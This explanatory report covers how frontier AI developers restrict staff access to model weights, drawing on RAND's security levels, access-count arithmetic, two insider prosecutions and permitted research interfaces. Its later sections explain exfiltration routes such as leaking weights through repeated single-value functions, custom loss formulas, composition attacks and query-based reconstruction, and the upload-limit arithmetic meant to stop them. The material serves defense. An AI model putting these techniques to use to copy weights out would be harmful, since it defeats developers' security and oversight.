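# Limiting and authorizing personnel access to frontier model weights

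## What are model weights, and how does their classification decide who may touch them?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. They are stored in files, and anyone with a complete copy can run the model. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable of their time, must therefore decide which of their personnel may access the files, what they may do with them, who must approve it beforehand and how long the permission lasts. Most of the rules come from ordinary information security. Some of the stricter ones resemble practices in nuclear weapons handling, intelligence agencies and banks, where institutions have long prohibited any employee from doing certain things alone.

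Sella Nevo of the RAND Corporation, a US nonprofit research organization, and Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs told SecurityWeek, a trade news site, that "weights" is "a casual term for all the trainable parameters of an AI model". Both men worked on *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which set out the benchmarks still used in this field. In training, a program feeds the model data and adjusts the parameters in small steps until the outputs improve. The result is a very large set of numbers. RAND put the storage for frontier models in the terabytes and expected it to grow. This helps defenders a little, because a file that large is hard to move unnoticed.

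### Why a copy is enough

Customers normally use a commercial model through an online service. The developer runs the model on machines it controls, filters inputs and outputs, monitors for abuse, and suspends accounts. These safeguards rely on software separate from the weights, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without them. The developer also trains the model to tend to refuse dangerous requests. This tendency is copied with the weights, but anyone who holds them can train it out.

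According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warned in a joint paper on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, that holders can alter or remove a model's safety behavior and that the provider's own safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". Further training, merging with another model or compression can weaken the built-in protections while leaving performance intact. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would be in the same position, although the developer had not chosen to release them.

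A developer cannot take back a stolen copy of the weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Training a model also costs far more than running it. RAND gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while a trained model can produce a thousand tokens (fragments of words) for less than half a cent. At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Apart from the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (its structure before training), and might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

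RAND ranks weights above a developer's other secrets partly because they are the end product of its computing power, data and research. Another reason weights get the strictest access rules is that such rules have a chance of working on them. Weights are bulky, a developer can keep them in a few places, and most people who use them never need to read them. An engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it, and many more people need to know it. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial vendors, so the developer never had exclusive control of it.

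On value alone, ranking weights above algorithmic methods is debatable. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call the techniques behind AI progress some of the field's most strategically valuable assets. They report that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who stole the methods could save years. But the methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so no one can lock them in a server. They accept that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth of five security levels and its methods only at the second, if it judges the weights the likelier target. Someone with the weights can also work out some of the methods that produced them.

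### Five kinds of contact

"Access to the model" can mean many different things. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI, 2026), a London think tank, built a matrix of kinds of access against kinds of risk for outside evaluators of frontier models. One evaluator may get a limited query interface while another sees the model's internals, its infrastructure or its training environment, according to the Croatian technology magazine Bug's *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora*. Rules for employees can be just as vague about access, and they need to treat at least five acts separately.

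Anyone who can read a model's weights can also copy them, a step RAND calls trivial. Pretraining engineers, who run the long first stage of training, work most closely with the weight files because their programs save versions of the model during training. Someone also has to copy the full weights when the company opens a new data center. Few other jobs involve handling the weights directly, but many people may have permission to read them because access was granted out of habit or convenience.

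**Running code that can read the file.** The employee never opens the weights but writes a program that does. This is how fine-tuning researchers, who train a finished model further for a narrower purpose, do their work, as do inference engineers, who make the model answer quickly and cheaply for customers, and interpretability researchers, who study its internal workings. Such access can expose as much as reading the file directly. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight by its position. Running it once is harmless, but an engineer can repeat it until they have the whole model. Much popular software for debugging and interpretability research routinely gives full access to the weights. Permission to run code therefore amounts to permission to copy the weights, unless the code has to go through a permitted interface, which is a reviewed software route that makes copying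 difficult.

One kind of contact with the weights is changing the code or settings that protect the file, including the access lists, encryption, logs and permitted interface. Security engineers need this contact, and so do some of the people who build the training and serving systems. An employee who has no permission to read the weights but can edit the access list can grant themselves that permission.

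**Administering the machines.** Operations staff, often called site reliability engineers, install updates, replace failed parts and restart servers. They don't need to read the weights to do this work, but administrator rights on a computer commonly include the ability to read the data stored on it, and a technician in the data center can reach the hardware. RAND specifically recommends training site reliability engineers and staff who manage storage settings about configuration mistakes that could expose the weights.

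**Querying the model** means sending it text and getting text back. Nearly everyone at the company does this and, after release, so does the public. An attacker who collects enough of the answers can train an imitation of the model. Developers address this risk by limiting and monitoring queries, and it has little to do with which employee holds which permission.

From its second security level upward, RAND uses the term "sensitive interactions" to cover direct access to the weights, code that can access them, and any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. Using the model to produce answers doesn't count. This definition is broader than most people's idea of "having access", which is useful because a developer that counted only the people who can open the weight file would miss those who maintain the code and configuration that protect it.

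### Least privilege, standing access and the insider

All such rules rest on the principle of least privilege. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, includes it in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The version reproduced in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* limits each user, and each process acting on a user's behalf, to the access that assigned tasks require. Including processes matters for AI work because programs access the weights more than people do. A related control in FedRAMP's *rev5 control guidance*, the US government's rules for cloud services, requires people with security privileges to use an ordinary account for everything else. For example, an engineer who can change encryption settings from one account should read email from another.

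RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to AI systems in general. It tells organizations to encrypt model weights, restrict them to authorized personnel and tie access to each person's role and privileges. This advice is sound but not very demanding, since a company can follow it and still authorize several hundred people.

Least privilege limits how much a person can do, but not for how long. Standing access is permission that stays in force whether or not anyone is using it. If a researcher with standing access fine-tunes a model in March and moves to another project in April, the permission is still there in October. The researcher no longer needs it, but it would be very useful to anyone who steals their credentials.

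The danger also comes from insiders, people who can do harm through access the organization gave them, whether on purpose, under pressure or by mistake. *A Risk Management Approach to the "Insider Threat"* treats being an insider as a matter of degree that depends on a person's access, knowledge and trust, and it counts knowledge and trust as forms of access. On this view, a former colleague who remembers how the storage system works is still an insider to some degree.

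RAND consulted 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and asked them to estimate how likely different attackers were to succeed by different routes. The estimates gave amateurs and opportunists at most a 20 percent chance of succeeding through bribery or extortion. For a group that includes crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, the chance was 60 to 80 percent. These are judgments about an average technology company with basic defenses, and success means only a real step toward the weights. Still, they suggest that bribing an employee is well within reach of attackers who are not states.

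The standard complement to least privilege is separation of duties, which splits a risky task among several people so that, for instance, the employee who requests access cannot also grant it. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* combines the two in one recommendation and covers strict control of privileged users in another.

### From a class to a rule

Classifying information means sorting it by the harm its loss would cause and setting handling rules for each class. Weights are sorted mostly by what the model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that each developer policy it studied set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. As a model approaches a threshold, the policies call for stronger security around its weights.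 An engineer who hasn't changed jobs or done anything wrong can therefore lose access because a test showed the model to be more dangerous than its predecessor. Once a developer has published a model's weights, RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies.

The rules come from RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND defines each level by the class of attacker it should stop and lists the measures it considers the minimum. It does not say which model belongs at which level.

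SL1 is meant to stop amateurs. The company keeps the weights behind an access control system, gives access only to the relevant subgroups of employees, and logs which accounts access the weights and when. Least privilege at this level is based on a few broad roles, such as engineering or human resources. A text message is acceptable as the second step of a login.

SL2 is meant to defend against professional attackers who take opportunities as they come. The weights now stay on servers and off laptops. Employees must connect through the internal network or a secure tunnel into it. They must also prove who they are with a hardware security key, a small physical device, for every sensitive interaction or after a short lapse of perhaps 60 seconds. The system records each interaction in a log that no one can edit. RAND limits access to sensitive assets to relevant employees, including "the full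 relevant development team". Researchers may copy the weights to other servers, provided the company keeps finding those copies and holding them to the same rules.

So SL2 does a good deal to verify that a user is the right employee, but very little to restrict what that employee can do. RAND acknowledges that its threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, although it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

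Insiders enter at SL3, alongside organized cybercrime, and the rules change character. Membership of the team is no longer enough:

- Authorized users reach the weights only through permitted interfaces. RAND rules out direct reading, with an exception for work on a computer cut off from all networks, in a room where security staff stop storage devices from coming in or going out.
- The more flexible interfaces go only to people with a concrete need. RAND also caps the headcount for each, and its experts disagreed sharply over how low the numbers should go.
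- Nobody has persistent access. Permissions need periodic renewal.
- At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. This is multi-party authorization, a system rule that an action goes ahead only after at least one other person approves it. RAND insists that no back route may get around it.
- An authorized copy of the full weights needs approval each time from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

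RAND adds background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Limits on what employees can do also help against outsiders, because an intruder who steals an employee's password or takes over their laptop can do only what that employee could.

SL4, which is meant to stop a capable intelligence agency, adds physical security to the software controls. The company physically isolates the weights, leaving only a few managed connections to the outside. Guards and digital systems cover every route in, so that no one person or pair can reach the machines without further approval, and the company records every entry both in a visitor book and electronically. Nobody may bring in a phone or laptop. Changes to the interface code take effect only after a delay, such as 24 hours, so that several colleagues have time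 to notice a malicious change and block it. For staff with direct access, RAND points to the Personnel Reliability Program, the US vetting scheme for people who work with nuclear weapons.

SL5 is meant to protect against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Under RAND's recommendations, no one, however senior or thoroughly vetted, may interact with the system unless other trusted, authorized people are present. Several people must approve any transfer of information out of the isolated network, and such transfers should be rare. The recommendations also rule out key recovery, so a company that loses a key loses the data. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) revises that judgment only for running trained models. It holds that companies can build SL5 facilities for this purpose with existing technology if they accept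 limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Those limits suit a finished model that answers questions, but they would hamper a research team that rewrites its code every day.

How much weight to give RAND's security levels depends on the level. RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed much more about the higher levels, which would also change working life the most. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

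### The 2026 framework for SL3

RAND has since turned the middle security level into something closer to a checklist. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 security controls, adapted from NIST's SP 800-53, to address 31 routes to the weights that RAND rates as highly feasible for attackers. RAND designed the controls so that a developer could put them in place step by step within six to 12 months. If that estimate is right, a company could go from trusting its whole development team to having controls designed with insiders in mind in about a year. The timeline is a design target, though, and RAND's summary doesn't cite any developer's experience to support it.

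That summary gives totals but does not name individual controls. The NIST catalogue shows which personnel access controls RAND could choose from. NIST groups its controls into low, moderate and high baselines, which are starter sets for systems whose failure would do increasing harm. *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, on myctrl.tools, lists the controls in each baseline. Account management (AC-2) is in all three. Its extensions include automatic handling of temporary and emergency accounts and disabling the accounts of high-risk individuals, both of which are in the moderate and high baselines. Another extension, monitoring accounts for unusual use, is only in the high baseline. Separation of duties (AC-5) is in the moderate and high baselines.

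Dual authorization, which requires two people to approve a command before it takes effect, is NIST control AC-3(2), and it is in none of NIST's baselines. In the US Defense Department's cloud rules, as listed in myctrl.tools' *DoD SRG vRev 5*, separation of duties starts at impact level 4, but dual authorization appears only at level 6, the level for classified information. A developer that adopted even NIST's high baseline without additions would therefore get good account management and divided duties but no second approver. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 already includes two approvers for sensitive code, so a framework that follows it has to add a control from outside the baselines, and AC-3(2) is the relevant one.

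### One developer, before and after

The table uses an invented developer to show how the rules affect particular jobs. The developer classifies weights as "confidential", which follows RAND's SL2, or "restricted", the top class, which follows SL3. Its newest model has just crossed a capability threshold, so the company moves that model's weights from confidential to restricted. In the table, an arrow separates the old rule from the new one, and a cell without an arrow contains a rule that didn't change.

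| Job | Read the file | Run code that can read it | Change protective code or settings | Administer the machines | Query the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | yes → no | any code → reviewed training code | yes → with a second approver | no | yes |
| Fine-tuning | yes → no | any code → reviewed interface | no | no | yes |
| Inference engineering | yes → no | any code → reviewed serving code | yes → with a second approver | no | yes |
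| Operations | yes → no | any code → no | yes → with a second approver | yes → renewable permission | yes |
| Security | no | no | yes → with a second approver | no | yes |

Thirteen of the 25 cells change. The biggest change is in the first column, where four of the five jobs could read the file and now none can, apart from supervised exceptions such as the isolated room or an approved full copy. In principle, everyone can still do their work. The pretraining engineer still trains the model, but through a reviewed program that reads the weights in the engineer's place. The fine-tuning researcher is probably affected most, because research involves trying code that no one has reviewed. Security staff never read the weights, but they too are now restricted, because they can no longer change the access controls alone.

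The operations row is the least reliable. The company can write "no" under reading, but a server has to decrypt the weights to use them, and a person with full administrative rights over a running server may find a way to the decrypted copy. Encrypting the stored file does not prevent this. At SL4, RAND protects the decrypted copy with confidential computing, where the hardware keeps the decryption key inside a protected area of the chip and runs only audited, signed code there. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favored the technique, but in mid-2024 they considered it not yet ready for production, and the versions then available for AI chips did not protect against someone with physical access to the machine. In one of RAND's two storage options at SL5, a specialized tamperproof device would hold the weights themselves and allow only inference and limited fine-tuning. RAND judged this far more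 robust than its other approaches but knew of no existing implementation.

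## How many people should have access?

The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 benchmarks disagreed about how many people a developer should authorize to access its weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts that number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others said such a deep cut would not be necessary, feasible or justified. Of the 32 interviewees, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security and six in other senior jobs. Six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier developers, and only two specialized in insider threats. People in such different jobs might well disagree about the right number, but RAND does not say who held which view.

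The objections that cutting the number of people with access is unnecessary, infeasible and unjustified are separate arguments. The cut is unnecessary if the developer can get the same protection another way, infeasible if too many jobs depend on the weights, and unjustified if the lost work outweighs the added safety. RAND suggests softening the trade-off with permitted interfaces. This mainly addresses feasibility, since an engineer who can work through such an interface no longer needs a place on the most sensitive list.

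### The numbers RAND chose

Despite the dispute, RAND included three figures in its benchmark for SL3, the first level whose threat model includes insiders. At most 100 people may run code of their choice on the weights through an interface that limits data output. At most 50 may work with the weights directly on a network isolated from all others. At most 20 may copy the weights.

RAND shows no calculation behind the figures and does not say whether the groups overlap. The total is 170 people if nobody belongs to more than one group, and 100 if the largest group includes everyone in the others. Only the limit on copying falls in the range the stricter experts wanted.

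RAND sets no limit on the number of researchers who fine-tune a model through narrow, reviewed functions, saying only that they should be trusted. It also sets none for the engineers who edit the interface code or the staff who run the servers, so a developer could stay within all three caps and still have many more employees whose betrayal would endanger the weights.

RAND keeps the same caps at SL4 and SL5 and instead restricts what each authorized person can do. The strictest restriction is an SL5 storage option in which nobody can read the weights, which makes the number of authorized people matter much less. RAND's summary of its 2026 framework for SL3 does not include a headcount.

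No frontier developer is known to publish how many of its people can read its weights, copy them or run unrestricted code on them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that many people end up with access to a model's weights because many teams take part in training it. The paper names least privilege as the first defense but gives no figure. It also describes closed models as those where access to the weights is "tightly controlled", which can be true even when a very large group has access. OpenAI's public statements are no more precise. According to The Indian Express, the company said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code repositories with strict access controls.

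The dispute is hard to judge because figures on how many people have access today are missing. Cutting access to 20 people would be an administrative nuisance for a developer that now has 60, but would require one with 1,000 to reorganize how it does research.

### The arithmetic behind a short list

Sella Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's benchmarks, argued for keeping the number small in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He doubted that the head of any frontier developer could be at least 98 percent sure, for each of 50 employees, that the person wouldn't steal the weights. Suppose such a group existed and all 50 could read the weights. If each had a 98 percent chance of staying honest, the chance that all of them would is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. That leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of a leak.

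In general, let *p* be the chance that an authorized person becomes compromised within a year, whether they leak on purpose, give in to pressure or lose control of their account. The chance that this person is not compromised is 1 − *p*. If *N* people each run the same risk independently, the chance that none of them is compromised is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Subtracting the chance that exactly one is compromised, *Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1), gives the chance that at least two are.

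The table uses an illustrative *p* of 0.1 percent, or one person in a thousand each year. This is far more optimistic than Nevo's value. The rows for 100, 50 and 20 people match RAND's three caps.

| People with access | At least one compromised in a year | At least two compromised in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

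For short lists, the middle column is close to *N* times *p*, so removing half the people removes about half the risk. For long lists, the same cut reduces the risk much less. A company that cut its list from 5,000 people to 2,500 would lower the chance of at least one compromised person only from 99 percent to 92 percent. This supports the experts who asked for an aggressive reduction, because a moderate cut at a large developer causes most of the annoyance but lowers the risk very little.

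The chance of two compromised people, in the right-hand column, falls faster because it depends roughly on the square of the headcount. Going from 200 people to 20 divides the chance of one compromised person by about nine and the chance of two by about 90. The chance of two matters wherever a developer uses multi-party authorization, since one compromised employee then cannot take a dangerous action alone. The column also gives the other side of the dispute some support. With 200 authorized people and a second person required for every dangerous action, the chance that enough people are compromised is 1.7 percent. With 20 people who can each act alone, it is 2.0 percent. On these assumptions, a developer that cannot run its research with 20 people could get about the same protection by keeping 200 and never letting any of them act alone.

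If anything, the right-hand column overstates the danger from unconnected pairs, because two compromised employees might work for different attackers or be unable to approve each other's requests.

Even when few people have access, the risk grows over time. Over five years, 20 people have the same total exposure as 100 people in one year, so the chance that at least one is compromised reaches 9.5 percent. The chance is higher if the developer replaces members of the group during that period, because more than 20 people will then have had access.

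These results depend heavily on *p*, and there is little evidence for any one value. If *p* is 2 percent a year, a list of 20 people has a 33 percent chance of including at least one compromised person. If it is 0.01 percent, the chance is only 9.5 percent even with 1,000 people. RAND's interviewees estimated that the most capable states would succeed more than 80 percent of the time when they tried bribery or similar persuasion against an average company. If that risk were spread evenly over 200 employees, *p* would be at least 0.8 percent, eight times the value in the table. The comparison is loose because those estimates are for one attack rather than one year and count partial success, but it suggests that 0.1 percent is too low for a developer that a leading intelligence service has decided to target.

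### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Employees do not all carry the same risk, and the people left on a short access list may be the ones an attacker most wants to target. RAND cites Marcus Klingberg, the deputy head of Israel's Institute of Biological Research, who passed information about chemical and biological weapons research to the Soviet Union. His position would have put him on almost any short list there. A developer that shortens its list by seniority may remove hundreds of people who posed little danger and keep most of the risk. It is better to identify which permissions would do the most damage if misused, and to check whether the people who hold them still use them.

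A short access list also makes it easier for attackers to choose targets. They can study every one of 20 people, but with 1,000 they have to spread their effort out or guess well. According to RAND, operations against employees often start with a search for people who have access and are vulnerable or influential. A recruiter working for a foreign government can hide that connection. They might pose as a transparency campaigner to someone who thinks AI companies are too secretive, or describe a plan to slow AI down to someone who thinks it is advancing too fast.

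So the chance that any one person is compromised, *p*, may rise as the number of people with access, *N*, falls. In an extreme case, a developer cuts its list from 1,000 people to 20, and *p* rises from 0.1 percent to 5 percent. The chance that at least one person is compromised is then 64 percent, about the same as before the cut.

That extreme is unlikely. Many people would refuse however hard an attacker tried, and the developer can also concentrate its resources on a smaller group. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes regular screening, physical protection and counterintelligence support for employees who handle sensitive material. A company can provide bodyguards for 20 people, but hardly for 1,000. Cutting access deeply therefore probably does lower the risk, though by less than the table implies, and nobody has published data showing how much less.

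The assumption that matters most for the right-hand column is that each person is compromised independently. One attack can compromise several people at once, especially if it targets their accounts rather than their loyalty. In July 2026, according to The Indian Express, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used a rival developer's model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some of the company's internal systems. OpenAI says that its main code repository, which was among those systems, does not contain model weights. But the same method worked against several employees, and the formula treats those compromises as independent events.

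Suppose that one compromise in ten leads to the compromise of a second authorized person, because both used the same vulnerable software or because one recruited the other. For 200 people, the chance that at least two are compromised rises from 1.7 percent to about 3.4 percent. For 20 people, it rises about tenfold, from 0.02 percent to 0.2 percent. The 20-person list is still much safer, but most of its remaining risk now comes from linked compromises. Cutting headcount further would not reduce these very much, and using separate devices and approvers from different teams would help more.

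A very small group also creates bottlenecks. Suppose a developer allows 20 people to copy weights and needs some of them available around the clock. Three shifts leave six or seven people on duty, and fewer when some are on leave or in meetings. At SL3, each full copy also needs several approvals. If a new data center needs the weights while the people required to copy them or approve the copy are asleep, colleagues will be tempted to share an account or keep a spare copy somewhere convenient. Either shortcut would give people who aren't on the access list a way to reach the weights, without changing the official headcount.

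Members of a small group may be better able to notice changes in a colleague, an advantage the formula leaves out. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of convicted employees who had taken information out of their organizations. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed worrying behavior, or a change in behavior, before the arrest. The study does not show that small teams notice more, but this seems plausible because most people in a group of 1,000 have never met.

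### Two prosecutions

Two recent US prosecutions involve insiders at frontier AI developers, but neither concerns model weights.

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on software for its supercomputing data centers. In May 2022 he began moving confidential files to a personal cloud account. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, prosecutors said he copied material into Apple Notes, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. In December 2023, after Google learned of some uploads, an internal investigator confronted him, and he said he wanted a record of his own work. Prosecutors alleged that by then he had founded one AI company in China and was working with another.

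At trial, prosecutors presented evidence that the former Google engineer had taken more than 2,000 pages. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) says they contained detailed designs for Google's own AI chips, systems built on graphics processors, software that coordinates thousands of chips to train and run large models, and custom networking hardware. It does not list model weights, so someone who stole these files would learn how to build the hardware and software for training a model but would not have a trained model.

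In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The trade secret convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced him to 12 months in prison minus one day. By October, when the US State Department sanctioned his business network, he was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

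Giving fewer people access to Google's weights would have made no difference to this theft. Even a strict access list for the data-center software would probably have included Ding, because his job was to develop it. Tighter limits on the chip and network designs might have reduced what he could take, but press accounts leave unclear whether his work required them. Detection was the clearer failure. About 19 months passed between the first upload and the confrontation, and an alert on confidential material going to a personal account could have stopped him much sooner, however many people had permission to read it.

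The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan is at a much earlier stage. US agents arrested the 35-year-old OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, in October 2026, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that the company found an audio recorder on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. According to the complaint, security footage showed Alfozan near the conference room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to enter it. OpenAI then installed a camera, which allegedly recorded him entering and checking behind the television. The complaint does not specify what he meant to do with any recordings.

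OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. No court has ruled on the allegations. He could face up to five years in prison if convicted, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*.

The number of people authorized to access the weights would not have affected this alleged act either. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI already restricted who could use the conference room, but an employee outside that group got in and planted a recorder. The room had no camera at the time. Limiting the number of authorized people helps only if the company can physically or technically keep everyone else out.

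One of the allegations suggests how attackers might find the members of a small group. According to court documents cited by The Indian Express, Alfozan allegedly used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. An insider looking for the 20 people who can copy weights could ask such a tool similar questions, or search the calendar for meetings about a new data center. A developer that shortens its list therefore has reason to keep the names confidential too. At SL4, RAND similarly recommends that the company treat details of its weight security system as sensitive and that employees not discuss them outside secure locations.

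These two cases cannot be used to estimate *p*, because both men came to light when someone noticed them, and an insider who succeeded in stealing weights might leave no public trace. The cases do indicate that a rule covering only the weights leaves other valuable targets unprotected, since Ding took designs and software, while Alfozan allegedly wanted to hear what executives said to each other. To protect such information, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization the central principle, so that each employee sees only what their work requires. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, where, as some employees had warned, anyone with access could see the details of projects unrelated to their own work. Dividing such a repository requires a separate access list for each project, and an engineer like Ding would still belong on at least one of them.

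## Can researchers use the weights without being able to copy them?

Researchers who can run experiments on a model but cannot copy its weights need not be counted among the people with access to them. Suppose 200 people at a developer work with the weights, and 180 of them could do their jobs through software that makes copying impractical. Only the other 20 could then copy the weights. At the earlier rate of one compromise per thousand people a year, the yearly chance that at least one person who could copy the weights is compromised falls from 18 percent to 2 percent, without anyone losing a project. But if the software fails to prevent copying, the 180 still have access, and the developer may not know it.

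RAND's SL3 benchmark describes three permitted interfaces of this kind. One is the isolated room already described. The other two let people work from their own desks, either by restricting what code may do with the weights or by letting researchers run any code and restricting how much data comes out.

### Reviewed functions only

Under the stricter design, the security team certifies a small set of functions, and no other code may access the weights. For ordinary use of the model, a function accepts text and returns the next token or the model's score (logit) for each candidate token. The user never sees the values computed in between.

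Fine-tuning takes more, because the researcher has to find out how to adjust the model. RAND proposes two functions for it, which would work together like this:

1. The researcher sends in embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. The server runs them through the model and returns the results from the final layer. This is the forward pass.
2. On their own machine, the researcher compares the results with the desired ones and calculates how the error would change if each number changed slightly. These rates of change are called gradients.
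3. The researcher sends the gradients for the final layer back to the server, which works backward through the model and returns the gradients for the inputs. This is the backward pass.

The researcher now knows how to change the inputs to reduce the error. To change the weights, the server would have to apply the update itself, using gradients it calculated during the backward pass. RAND does not describe this step in detail, but the step does not require the weights to leave the server.

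Certifying a function is harder than it looks, because a function that returns very little per call can still leak the whole model over many calls. The code mentioned earlier returns one weight by its position. A 1 TB model that stores each weight in 16 bits (two bytes) has 500 billion weights, so a program that called the function a million times a second would have all of them in under six days.

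RAND warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights through a function that returns a loss, if researchers can submit any formula for calculating it. The loss is a single number that training programs use to measure how badly the model did, and researchers often write their own formulas for it. A toy model with two weights might multiply one input by the first weight and another input by the second, then add the results. If an engineer sends the inputs 1 and 0 with a formula that returns the model's output unchanged, the "loss" is the first weight. The inputs 0 and 1 give the second. A real model combines its weights in far more complicated ways, but each answer still narrows down what they can be. If the formula may refer to the weights directly, as the common penalty on large weights does, the engineer can request them one at a time.

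Reviewers therefore have to consider what a function reveals over millions of calls, and what it reveals in combination with other functions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "composition attacks" for operations that are each authorized but together leak data. The document is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical group includes security engineers from frontier developers. It notes that current protected AI chips have no mechanism to prevent such attacks.

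Even a plain query interface can leak a small part of a model's weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2024 that recovered the exact final layer of a model through queries alone. At SL4, RAND suggests adding small random changes to the scores the model returns, which should make this kind of reconstruction harder.

### Any code, but a narrow exit

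For researchers who need more than a fixed set of functions, RAND proposes a server with two connections. Researchers upload code and data through an input-only connection, and the code runs with full access to the weights. The results come back through a second connection, which limits their volume. A dishonest researcher could write a program that reads every weight, but sending them all out through that connection would take too long.

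Upload limits can protect weights only because weights are so large. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, contrasts them with emails and source code, which are small enough to be sent out under almost any limit. He argues that, in the extreme case, a cap on total uploads could protect weights even from an attacker who had completely taken over the servers.

RAND advises developers to calculate a model's size at 4 bits per weight, because models still perform decently at that precision and a thief wouldn't need the rest. At that precision, the 1 TB model takes up 250 GB. In RAND's example, each approved researcher has a quota of 1 GB of output a month. Copying the model out through one account would therefore take 250 months, or about 21 years, by which time the model would probably be worthless.

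RAND's example also allows up to 50 accounts with a quota. Together they can take out 50 GB a month, enough to remove the whole model in five months. Fifty researchers are very unlikely to conspire, but an intruder could take over their accounts without their cooperation. The developer therefore also needs to cap the total, and RAND suggests keeping it below, for example, 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. If the developer calculates that from the 4-bit size, the limit is 2.5 GB a year across all accounts, and removing the model would take a century.

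### RAND's figures do not convert into one another

RAND gives several widely different figures for the output limit, as if they described the same restriction. The table converts them using 30-day months and decimal units.

| Figure in RAND's example | Bits per second | Output per month | Time to remove 250 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits a second | 100 | 32 MB | 634 years |
| 400 KB an hour | 889 | 288 MB | 71 years |
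| 1 GB a month, one account | 3,086 | 1 GB | 21 years |
| 1 GB a month, 50 accounts | 154,000 | 50 GB | 5 months |
| 1 percent of 1 TB a year, in total | 2,537 | 822 MB | 25 years |

The 100 bits a second is RAND's estimate of how fast a person can read. It is a reason for the limit, not the limit itself. A connection that allows 400 KB an hour carries almost nine times as much, but a researcher who used it nonstop for a month would still use less than a third of a 1 GB monthly quota.

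The biggest mismatch is between the monthly quotas and the total cap. Fifty accounts with 1 GB a month each are allowed to take out 600 GB a year, which is 60 percent of the 1 TB file and more than twice the size of the 4-bit version. The figures fit together best if the limit of 400 KB an hour applies to the whole server. That allows 3.5 GB a year, which is 0.35 percent of the full file but 1.4 percent of the 4-bit version, which RAND recommends using for the calculation. RAND offers all these numbers as examples, and a developer shouldn't copy the monthly quota without also setting a total cap.

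### How small can a thief make the file?

The 4-bit assumption may also overstate how much data an attacker would need to copy. As a safety margin, RAND suggests treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory. It adds that in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

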